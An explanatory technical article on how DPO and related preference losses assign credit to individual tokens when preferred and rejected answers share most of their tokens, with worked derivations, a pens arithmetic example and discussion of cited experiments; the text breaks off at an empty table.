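# Token-level credit assignment when preferred and rejected answers share most tokens

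## What does a preference loss compare, and what is credit assignment?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect prompts with two answers each, mark the better answer in every pair, and adjust the model so that the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Each mark applies to a whole answer, but the model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and training can only change the probabilities of those tokens. Token-level credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens made one answer better than the other. The problem takes an unusual form when the two answers are nearly the same, because most of the tokens appear both in the answer that training should favour and in the one it should discourage.

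### Tokens, probabilities and a pair of answers

The pieces are tokens: words, fragments of words, numerals, punctuation marks. At each position the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. They depend on the context, meaning the prompt and all of the answer's tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its next-token probabilities, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues set out in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

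$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log p_1 + \log p_2 + \cdots + \log p_n, \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer, which has $n$ tokens. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, the tokens before it are $y_{<t}$, and $p_t$ is the probability of $y_t$ in that context. The model is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$.

For example, suppose the prompt is "There are 3 boxes of 4 pens and 2 single pens. How many pens are there?" The preferred answer, $y_w$, is "3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 2 = 14. The answer is 14." The rejected answer, $y_l$, is the same with 16 in place of 14. If each word, number, symbol or punctuation mark counts as one token, both answers have 17 tokens and line up position by position.

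| Positions | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3 × 4 = 12 , 12 + 2 = | 3 × 4 = 12 , 12 + 2 = | shared prefix |
| 11 | 14 | 16 | first differing token |
| 12–15 | . The answer is | . The answer is | shared suffix |
| 16 | 14 | 16 | second difference |
| 17 | . | . | shared suffix |

The shared prefix is the run of identical tokens at the start of both answers. It ends just before the first differing token, where the answers have different tokens after the same context. The shared suffix consists of the identical tokens after that point. Each of these tokens has a different context in the two answers, so the model can give it two different probabilities. For example, the word "The" follows a correct sum in one answer and a wrong sum in the other. At the second difference, both the token and the context differ.

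Suppose the model gives 14 a probability of 0.9 after "12 + 2 =" and gives 16 a probability of 0.02. Position 11 then contributes −0.11 to the preferred answer's log-probability and −3.91 to the rejected answer's. The gap at position 16 may be tiny, because a model that has just written "= 16. The answer is" will very probably write 16 again. Most of the rejected answer's improbability therefore comes from the token at position 11.

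### The DPO loss

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which raises the log-probability of every token in a set of good answers with equal weight. This stage includes no worse answers for comparison. Preference pairs add them, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) trains the model directly on these pairs. In the standard procedure, the fine-tuned model answers each prompt twice and people mark the better answer. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and DPO measures every change during training against it.

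The loss comes out of an older, two-stage method. There, developers first fit a reward model $r(x,y)$ to the preferences, assuming that the probability of a labeller choosing $y_w$ over $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far the distribution over answers has moved. This second problem has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

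$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ would require a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, both answers have the same prompt, and the preference formula uses only the difference of two rewards. So it drops out. What is left is the margin $m$. With $s(y)$ for an answer's log-ratio to the reference model, the margin is the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's:

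$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad m = s(y_w) - s(y_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$$

The training set's loss is the average over pairs. For one pair, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta s(y_w) - \nabla_\theta s(y_l)\big]$$

The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of $s(y)$ is just the gradient of the answer's log-probability under the trained model. Training steps against the gradient, so the bracketed term pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor in front scales this push and shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor produced summaries that degenerated into dozens of repetitions of the word "when".

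Beta appears twice in the factor. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so the margin is zero and the factor is $\beta/2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the DPO paper, the factor starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.027 once the margin reaches 10, so the pair still has a fair effect on the update. With $\beta = 0.5$, the paper's setting for summarisation, it starts at 0.25 but falls to about 0.003 at the same margin. With a larger beta, the factor therefore becomes negligible after a smaller departure from the reference model. This matches beta's role in the older method, where it sets the penalty for moving away from the reference.

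DPO's loss depends on each answer only through its total log-probability. Razin and colleagues give a general form that also covers several related losses, including IPO and SLiC. In this form, the loss is a decreasing function of the preferred answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's. Since only this difference has to grow, the loss can improve while the preferred answer becomes less likely, an effect they call likelihood displacement.

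### One label, many tokens

Substituting the sum over tokens into the gradient shows what a whole-answer verdict does at each position:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m) \Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

Every token of the preferred answer carries the same coefficient, and every token of the rejected answer carries its negative. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey, put DPO, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning into one token-by-token form and make the same observation. In the pens example, the first training step with $\beta = 0.1$ applies +0.05 to all 17 tokens of the correct solution and −0.05 to all 17 tokens of the wrong one, including its correct multiplication. (On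 the shared prefix the two cancel exactly, because the contexts are the same as well as the tokens.)

Tokens with equal coefficients can still change by different amounts. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, so if a token already has 99% probability, the gradient on that logit is only a hundredth of the coefficient. But all positions share the same network weights, so a change made for one token can shift the probabilities of others.

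Credit assignment is a much older problem than language models. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". They define the problem as learning from limited experience how much an action influences an outcome. For a language model, the actions are tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a long answer receives one reward at the end, and that it is hard to know which tokens were responsible.

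A more exact definition compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines the credit of a unit such as a token as a difference in expected reward. In simplified notation, for a token $a$ and an alternative $a'$ after the same context,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{answer continued from } a) - R(\text{answer continued from } a')\big]$$

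To measure the credit of 14 at position 11, one would write 14 after "12 + 2 =", let the model finish the answer many times, do the same with 16, and compare how often the final answer is right. The result depends on which model finishes the answer. A model that later corrects the sum would show a smaller difference than one that copies the number forward, so Zhang treats the alternative token and the rule for continuing as part of the definition.

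If a checker reads only the last number, changing the second differing token, at position 16, from 16 to 14 makes the rejected answer correct, even though the faulty sum remains. That token deserves a good deal of blame if we judge only the outcome, but almost none if we judge the reasoning, since "The answer is 16" correctly repeats the result from the line before it. The preference label is consistent with both assessments, and the DPO coefficient is the same for both differing tokens.

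*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes the original derivation of DPO as a bandit problem, a one-shot choice in which each complete answer is a single option. It also shows that the same loss follows from treating each token as a separate decision, with the margin written as a sum of per-token log-ratios. The trained model then has an implicit reward for each token, equal to $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the token's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The derivation doesn't establish whether these rewards match the credit each token deserves, which has to be tested empirically.

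Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers has the same difficulty. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of $G$ answers, or rollouts, to one prompt and gives each a reward $r_i$. The advantage of a rollout is its reward relative to the group,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

and training maximises the following quantity, averaged first over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group:

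$$\min\big[\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. The clipping removes any gain from pushing this ratio further than $\varepsilon$ from one in the favoured direction, and the last term, with a beta of its own, penalises distance from the reference model. The advantage has no index for position. If three of four rollouts end in 14 and earn 1, and one ends in 16 and earns 0, every token of the correct ones gets an advantage of +0.58 and every token of the wrong one gets −1.73, "3 × 4 = 12" included. Zhang calls this uniform treatment a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter answers. Some solutions to hard competition problems run past 30,000 tokens.

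Both methods are used today, sometimes on the same model. According to Wang and colleagues, the open model OLMo 3 was trained with DPO and then with reinforcement learning based on GRPO.

### Where nearly identical answers come from

The simplest way to get such a pair is to have one model answer the same prompt twice. *DeepSeekMath* describes DPO data of this kind for mathematics, where the fine-tuned model generates the solutions and a rule labels them by checking the final answer. Solutions to a short calculation tend to vary little, so a pair like the one about pens can turn up by chance.

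Longer answers to general requests overlap much less. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) counted the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into the other. The average was 427 for pairs written by the chat model LLaMA-2-7B and 542 for pairs with one answer from Gemma and one from Mistral. Pairs written entirely by Mistral averaged 526, only slightly fewer than the mixed pairs, so the fact that one model wrote both answers is weak evidence that their wording is similar.

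Search trees produce overlapping answers because two branches share everything up to the fork. Wang and colleagues list tree-structured rollouts among the ways to generate training answers. In these rollouts, a program keeps a partial solution and samples several continuations from it. A fork after "12 + 2 =" yields exactly the pens pair, with a long shared prefix and a known point of divergence.

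Other pairs come from deliberate editing. When a translator corrects a machine translation, the raw output can serve as the rejected answer and the corrected text as the preferred one. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) argues for using such data because a correction is also a judgement of what was wrong. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses an edit-distance algorithm to find the tokens that differ between a rejected answer and a "pseudo-winning" answer close to it.

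In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that small edits make credit easier to assign. Two independent answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and these spurious differences make it hard to tell which difference the label reflects. They had GPT-4-turbo minimally revise answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured overlap as the tokens common to both answers as a share of all tokens in either. The overlap was 43% for the revised pairs, 39% for two samples from the same model and 18% for existing pairs from other models. The measure ignores word order, so it does not show how long the shared prefix is, and 43% is still far below the overlap in the pens example.

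Their example shows why the distinction matters. Llama miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table as two instead of three. The revision corrected the count, but it also reworded the opening sentence and added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. The shared prefix therefore ends within the first sentence, before the error, and most of the text common to both answers is in the shared suffix.

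Safety training also supplies pairs whose answers mean nearly the same thing, whether their wording overlaps a little or a lot. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused many unsafe requests before Razin and colleagues had each model write two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model decided which one to prefer. DPO then applies its negative coefficient to every token of the rejected refusal.

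## Do tokens before the first difference receive contradictory signals?

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a common worry that tokens appearing in both answers give DPO a "conflicting learning objective", because the loss has to make the same token more likely and less likely at once. Meta's developers therefore masked the header tokens that open a message and the termination tokens that end it, leaving these formatting tokens out of the loss.

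Tokens before the first difference get no direct signal from plain DPO. The preferred answer pushes each token's probability up, and the rejected answer pushes the same probability down by the same amount, so the two cancel. Masking a header that opens both answers therefore changes nothing. This cancellation doesn't apply to termination tokens, because they follow different text in the two answers.

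### The derivation

Call the shared prefix $c$, the rest of the preferred answer $u$ and the rest of the rejected answer $v$. The log-probability of each answer then splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(u \mid x, c)$$

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, c)$$

The first term is the same number in both lines, because a token's probability depends only on the text before it. The usual software runs the shared prompt through the model twice, once per answer. In *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, Wang and Hegde (2024) used this fact to run it only once, and processed 1.1 to 1.5 times as many training examples per second with no effect on convergence.

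The reference model's log-probabilities split in the same way. Subtracting one answer's log-ratio from the other's gives the margin:

$$m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(u \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u \mid x, c)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, c)}$$

The prefix now appears only as context, so DPO on the original pair is the same as DPO on a pair whose prompt contains the prefix. In the pens example, the prompt would be the question followed by "3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 2 =", and the two answers would be "14. The answer is 14." and "16. The answer is 16.", with seven tokens each.

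The numbers show the same thing. For the token 12 at position 5, the first step's coefficients of +0.05 and −0.05 multiply the same gradient, so the sum is zero. Or suppose that training on other data has raised the log-probability of the ten-token prefix by 0.4. Both log-ratios then go up by 0.4 and the margin stays where it was. (Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, can leave a small random remainder if the two copies of the prefix get different random patterns.)

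Nothing here depends on the logistic function in DPO. If a loss is any function $f$ of the margin, its gradient is $f'(m)$ times the difference between the two answers' gradients, and the prefix has already dropped out of that difference. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, put ten preference losses into one general form, which makes it easy to see which of them qualify. IPO as first published does. Its loss is

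$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

so it pulls the margin towards a target, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. Above the target the whole gradient changes sign, and the prefix still cancels. SLiC qualifies if one leaves out its regulariser. What remains is a penalty that shrinks to zero once the preferred answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by a set amount.

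Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, see this cancellation as a defect because they want the model to learn the earlier steps too. Their example is much like the pens. Two solutions share "5 + 4 = 9 and 9 + 2 =" and then end in 11 and 15, so only the last token gets a gradient. In their pairs of complete reasoning paths for Bamboogle, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, the shared prefix made up 28% of the length. Training on complete paths gave a score 4.6% lower, in relative terms, than comparing alternatives at every step. That difference doesn't isolate the effect of cancellation, because the step-by-step method also trains on different pairs.

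Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a more specific complaint in *TAB-PO*, where they trained models to extract structured records from text. The rejected answer was often the same record as the preferred one, with one wrong label. If the model was unsure of a correct token before that label, DPO did nothing to make it surer. Their complaint is therefore that the prefix gets too little training, which is the opposite of the complaint in the Llama 3 report. For plain DPO, the algebra supports them.

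### Losses that leave a residue

Suppose a training step multiplies the gradient of every token in the preferred answer by $a_w$ and the gradient of every token in the rejected answer by $-a_l$. A token in the shared prefix then has the coefficient $a_w - a_l$. The two contributions cancel only if $a_w = a_l$, and several popular methods make them unequal.

SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens, $|y|$, and uses no reference model:

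$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma(q), \qquad q = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is the target gap. Each prefix token keeps the coefficient $\beta(1/|y_w| - 1/|y_l|)$, multiplied by a factor $\sigma(-q)$ that applies to the whole pair and is omitted from the table.

| Preferred length | Rejected length | Each prefix token | Each later preferred token | Each later rejected token |
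|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | +β/300 | +β/100 | −β/150 |
| 150 | 100 | −β/300 | +β/150 | −β/100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | +β/100 | −β/100 |

When the preferred answer is the shorter one, SimPO raises the prefix's probability, with a third of the strength it applies to the preferred answer's later tokens. When the lengths are reversed, it lowers the prefix's probability, with half the strength it applies to those later tokens. The quality of the prefix affects neither result, so a correct opening becomes less likely when the preferred answer is longer.

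These residues are small for each token but can add up. Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens, the rejected answer has 150, and they share the first 60. The shared prefix then has a total coefficient of +0.2β, compared with +0.4β for the preferred answer's remaining 40 tokens and −0.6β for the rejected answer's remaining 90. The pens pair would leave no residue because both answers have 17 tokens.

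With IPO, the signals on the shared prefix can either cancel or leave a residue, depending on the software. Yuan and colleagues point out that TRL, an open-source training library, averages each answer's log-probability over its tokens, although the original paper did not. IPO's developers later said that averaging works better. Averaging leaves the same length-dependent residue as SimPO, but the push on the prefix reverses once the averaged margin passes its target, because the gradient changes sign. Two experiments that both report using IPO may therefore treat shared prefixes differently.

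Another common change is to add a supervised fine-tuning term for the preferred answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The added fine-tuning term has no counterpart for the rejected answer, so it pushes the prefix upward. If $\alpha = 1$ and the fine-tuning loss is averaged over the answer's tokens, each token in the preferred pens answer gets an extra push of 1/17, or about 0.059. The push on each prefix token rises from zero to about +0.059, and the push on the first differing token, 14, rises from +0.05 to about +0.109. The fine-tuning term is the only direct signal on the prefix, and it consistently makes every prefix token more likely. SLiC's regulariser works in the same way.

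Fodeh and colleagues added a narrower version for the uncertain tokens that DPO neglects. It applies only to tokens in the preferred answer whose current probability is below a threshold, 0.87 in their main settings. If the model gave 12 a probability of 0.6 at position 5 of the pens solution, the term would raise that probability, even though 12 is in both answers.

KTO comes closest to sending contradictory signals. It needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, and it computes a separate loss for each. If both pens answers are in the same training batch, the coefficient on their shared prefix is

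$$\beta\big[\lambda_w\, \sigma'(\beta(s(y_w) - z)) - \lambda_l\, \sigma'(\beta(s(y_l) - z))\big], \qquad \sigma'(a) = \sigma(a)(1 - \sigma(a))$$

where $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ are the weights for good and bad answers and $z$ is a baseline common to both. At the start of training, both log-ratios $s$ and the baseline are zero. With equal weights the two parts then cancel. Later they usually don't. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, both weights are one, the baseline is still zero, and the log-ratios have reached +5 for the good answer and −15 for the bad one. The prefix then gets 0.0235 − 0.0149, or about +0.009. KTO can also place the two answers in different batches. In that case one step pushes the prefix up at full strength and another step pushes it down, and the model has changed in between.

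Token weights can also break the cancellation, and the effect may be the opposite of what the designers wanted. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies DPO's uniform β as an assumption. Replacing the uniform β with unequal weights preserves the cancellation as long as each prefix token has the same weight in both answers, as it would if the weight depended only on how common the token is.

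Several methods reweight tokens only in the rejected answer. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai et al., 2026) trains models for therapy dialogues with autistic children, in which the model should not agree with a child's mistakes. It uses pairs of short replies that differ by small edits. In the rejected reply, it increases the weight of the edited tokens and reduces the weight of the shared ones to protect the shared text from unwanted updates. Every token in the preferred reply keeps a weight of one. With a shared weight of 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, the net gradient coefficient on a prefix token would start at 0.05 − 0.025 = +0.025, whereas in plain DPO it is zero. The reduced weight therefore pushes the prefix's probability up, much like a weak fine-tuning term. This may well be useful, but it is still an update to the shared text.

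*GAW-PO* (2026) likewise weights only the rejected tokens, and never above their standard DPO weight, so the net signal on a shared-prefix token can only be zero or upward. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) scores only the tokens of incorrect solutions and penalizes most heavily those most likely to have caused the error. A harmless token in a shared prefix gets a small penalty in the incorrect solution and a full reward in the correct one, so it becomes more likely.

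### Why the prefix still moves

A zero coefficient means that the loss has no direct interest in the prefix. The probability of the prefix can change all the same, because the model uses the same parameters at every position. After a small DPO step with learning rate $\eta$, the change is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x),\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid x, c) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, c) \big\rangle$$

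The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive if the update for the later tokens also makes the prefix more likely, negative if it makes the prefix less likely, and zero if it does neither.

Yuan and colleagues show the difference with two simplified models. In one, each position has its own adjustable scores for the next token and shares no parameters with other positions. A DPO step then leaves the prefix's probabilities unchanged to first order. In the other, only the model's last layer is trained, and all positions share it. The two answers differ in their last token, and the model initially assigns equal probability to several candidates for that token.

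In this second model, let $H$ be the squared length of the internal vector from which the model predicts the last token, and let $P$ be the inner product in the formula above. The preferred answer's log-probability changes in proportion to $P + H$ and the rejected answer's in proportion to $P - H$, so the margin grows in proportion to $2H$ whatever the value of $P$. But if $P$ is larger than $H$, both answers become more likely, and if it is below $-H$, both become less likely. $P$ is a sum over all the prefix tokens, and Yuan and colleagues expect it to outweigh $H$ more often when the prefix is long.

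The pens example shows how this might happen. DPO raises 14 and lowers 16 after "12 + 2 =". The context at position 5, "3 × 4 =", is fairly similar, so the same change to the last layer will also raise 14 and lower 16 there. If the model already gave 14 more probability than 16 at position 5, then 14 gains more than 16 loses, and the correct token 12 becomes slightly less likely even though DPO did not penalise it.

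So drift in shared text doesn't contradict the algebra. Lai and colleagues found that shared tokens drifted further under DPO than under their own method, and that this drift went along with repetitive, overlong output. Their measurement included shared tokens after the first difference, which do have direct gradients.

Other training pairs can also change the probabilities of tokens in the prefix. A pair whose answers begin "3 × 4 = 12" and "3 × 4 = 11" first differs at position 5, so it directly trains the token that gets no direct signal from the original pair. Methods that compare single steps are designed to create such pairs. In reinforcement learning, a prefix may belong to many rollouts whose advantages need not sum to zero, so its tokens can still receive a net update.

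### Does it help to mask the prefix?

The derivation shows that masking the tokens before the first difference changes neither the loss nor the gradient in plain DPO. The best-known experiment with such a mask used a different loss.

In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to teach small models to reason at length. They built search trees of partial solutions and paired correct and incorrect paths from the same tree as preference data. Because they believed that overlapping tokens harm DPO, they chose incorrect paths that shared as short a prefix as possible with the correct one. Plain DPO still lowered the accuracy of a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on correct paths, from 51.4% to 41.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 12.4% to 2.0% on Blocksworld, a planning test. After DPO, the model failed to produce a final answer in 93.6% of Blocksworld cases.

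The researchers then added four remedies one after another. They used shorter solutions, replaced DPO with conservative DPO, added a fine-tuning loss with $\alpha = 1$, and finally masked the shared prefix. Conservative DPO allows for a small probability $\varepsilon$ that a preference label is wrong:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log \sigma(\beta m) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-\beta m)$$

This still depends only on the margin, so a shared prefix cancels here too. The table compares the last two stages, in per cent. Multi-IF tests instruction following over several turns.

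| Test | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| MATH | 48.6 | 51.0 |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Blocksworld | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| Multi-IF, Chinese | 72.3 | 72.0 |
| Multi-IF, English | 78.9 | 77.2 |
| Multi-IF, other languages | 78.1 | 79.1 |

Four scores went up and three went down. Yin and colleagues say the mask keeps shared tokens out of the gradient so that training concentrates on the differences. The preference part of their loss already does that without a mask, so any real effect must come through the fine-tuning term, and they do not state whether the mask covered it. If it did, the mask removed the upward push on the prefix's probability. It may also have strengthened the push on the tokens after the prefix. If the fine-tuning loss is an average over unmasked tokens, masking 300 tokens of a 1,000-token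 solution raises the weight of each remaining token from 1/1,000 to 1/700. If the mask covered only the preference part, the two stages had identical losses, and the differences in the table are noise.

Noise could account for most of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a simple 95% interval for a score $S$ on $N$ questions:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{S(1-S)/N}$$

For the 500 MATH problems, this margin is about 4.4 percentage points either way, which is larger than the gain of 2.4. Each of the 60 AIME problems is worth 1.7 points, so the drop amounts to about one problem. The Blocksworld gain is harder to dismiss. The scores are all multiples of 0.2, which would fit a test of 500 problems. With that many problems, the intervals would be about 8.6 ± 2.5 and 12.6 ± 2.9, which overlap only a little. But the formula accounts only for the choice of test questions. Training the same model twice can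 also give different scores, and Yin and colleagues report no repeated runs. A direct check would be to run plain DPO with and without the mask from the same random seed, since the two loss curves should agree up to rounding.

Lai and colleagues tried a broader mask, which removed the shared tokens from both replies wherever they occurred. The share of replies that avoided agreeing with the child's mistake or evasion fell from 92.31% with their one-sided weights to 87.91%, a difference of eight replies across 182 test cases. That is close to the 86.81% for plain DPO. The mask removed both the upward push on the prefix and the gradients on shared tokens after the first difference, so it is unclear which of them had been helping.

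## What happens to identical tokens after the first difference?

DPO gives identical tokens after the first difference a direct signal, which can make them less likely in the preferred answer. The two answers push the probability of the same token in opposite directions, but the pushes are rarely equal because the token appears in different contexts. Under the assumptions of a simplified model, Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected answer's push is stronger at every token of the shared suffix, and that a long enough suffix lowers the probability of the whole preferred answer.

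### Gradient entanglement

Their starting point applies to any pair of answers, similar or not. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and $g_l$ the gradient of the rejected answer's. A small DPO step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

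$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

In the first line, the squared length $\|g_w\|^2$ is the effect of raising the preferred answer's probability. The inner product is the side effect of lowering the rejected answer's probability. If the two gradients point in similar directions, lowering the rejected answer's probability also pushes the preferred answer's probability down. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence gradient entanglement. Three outcomes are possible.

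| Inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared lengths | rises | falls |
| Larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$ | falls | falls |
| Larger than $\|g_l\|^2$, smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$ | rises | rises |

To first order, the preferred answer's probability can't fall while the rejected one's rises. Subtracting the second formula from the first shows that the margin grows in proportion to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The loss therefore improves in all three cases, so a falling loss curve doesn't show which one is happening.

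The same condition can be written using the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. The preferred answer's probability falls when this cosine times the length of $g_l$ exceeds the length of $g_w$. The rejected answer's gradient must therefore be more than about 11% longer than the preferred answer's at a cosine of 0.9, and more than 25% longer at 0.8. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to summarise posts, the cosines were roughly in this range.

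A high cosine alone is weak evidence of harm, though, when the answers share a long prefix. The prefix adds the same vector to both gradients, which pulls the cosine towards 1. But that vector's squared length appears in the inner product and in both gradients' squared lengths, so it cancels in the two formulas and leaves only the spillover between positions described in the previous section.

How often each case occurs depends on the pairs. *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu et al., 2026) tracked 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions during DPO training. The probabilities of both answers fell in 75.4% of the pairs and rose in 21.2%. The preferred answer's probability rose and the rejected answer's fell, as intended, in only 3.4%. These pairs were not near-copies. The preferred solution was short and correct, and the rejected one was always longer. If the rejected solution was also correct, it had at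 least five more steps and at least 1.5 times as many tokens. Longer answers tend to have larger gradients because the gradient sums over more tokens, so both probabilities would probably fall in most of these pairs even without a shared suffix.

The results for SimPO fit this reading. With its division by length, the preferred answer rises as long as

$$\langle g_w, g_l\rangle < \frac{|y_l|}{|y_w|}\,\|g_w\|^2$$

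SimPO's condition is easier to satisfy than DPO's when the rejected answer is longer. Pan and colleagues found that the two answers moved apart in only 14.4% of pairs under SimPO, though this was about four times as often as under DPO.

### A position-by-position calculation

For nearly identical answers, Yuan and colleagues broke the change down by position. Their theorem covers two answers of equal length that differ in exactly one token. It uses the simplified model with separate scores for each position, so an update at one position doesn't affect the others. After the difference, the two contexts can give the same token different probabilities, but a training step changes the scores in both contexts by the same amount. This is like having fixed scores for each context plus a trainable adjustment shared by both.

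Before the difference the change is zero, as the cancellation requires.

At the difference, let $p_j$ be the probability of the preferred token and $p_k$ the probability of the rejected one. The derivative of $\log p_j$ is $1 - p_j$ with respect to the token's own score and minus the other token's probability with respect to any other score. The derivative of $\log p_k$ has the same form. Subtracting one from the other leaves +1 on the preferred token's score, −1 on the rejected token's score and zero on everything else. The resulting change in the preferred token's log-probability, leaving out the common factor $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, is

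$$\Delta \log p_j \approx 1 - p_j + p_k$$

The theorem as printed gives $1 + p_j - p_k$, which has the two signs swapped. The proof in the paper's appendix arrives at the correct expression, $1 - p_j + p_k$. Neither expression can be negative, so the differing token gains either way, but the error changes the size of the gain. Under the correct expression, the gain is smaller when the model already prefers the right token.

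After the difference, both answers contain the same token $v^*$. Let $p_w(v)$ be the probability of any token $v$ after the preferred context and $p_l(v)$ its probability after the rejected context. The same subtraction now removes the 1 that stood for the token actually written, because both answers wrote the same one. What remains on the score of each token $v$ is $p_l(v) - p_w(v)$. DPO therefore raises the tokens that were likelier in the rejected context and lowers those that were likelier in the preferred context, whichever token the answers contain. For the suffix token itself this gives

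$$\Delta \log p_w(v^*) \approx (1 - p_w(v^*))\,(p_l(v^*) - p_w(v^*)) - \sum_{v \neq v^*} p_w(v)\,(p_l(v) - p_w(v))$$

Yuan and colleagues assume that $v^*$ is at least as likely after the preferred context as after the rejected one, and that every other token is at most as likely. The first product is then zero or negative and the sum is zero or positive, so the suffix token can't gain.

Suppose a model gives 14 a probability of 0.5 and 16 a probability of 0.4, so it is less sure of the sum than the model in the pens example. Suppose also that each suffix token has probability 0.9 after the right number and 0.8 after the wrong one, with a single alternative token taking the rest. The suffix token's change in the preferred answer is then

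$$0.1 \times (0.8 - 0.9) - 0.1 \times (0.2 - 0.1) = -0.02$$

| Position | Change in preferred answer | Change in rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
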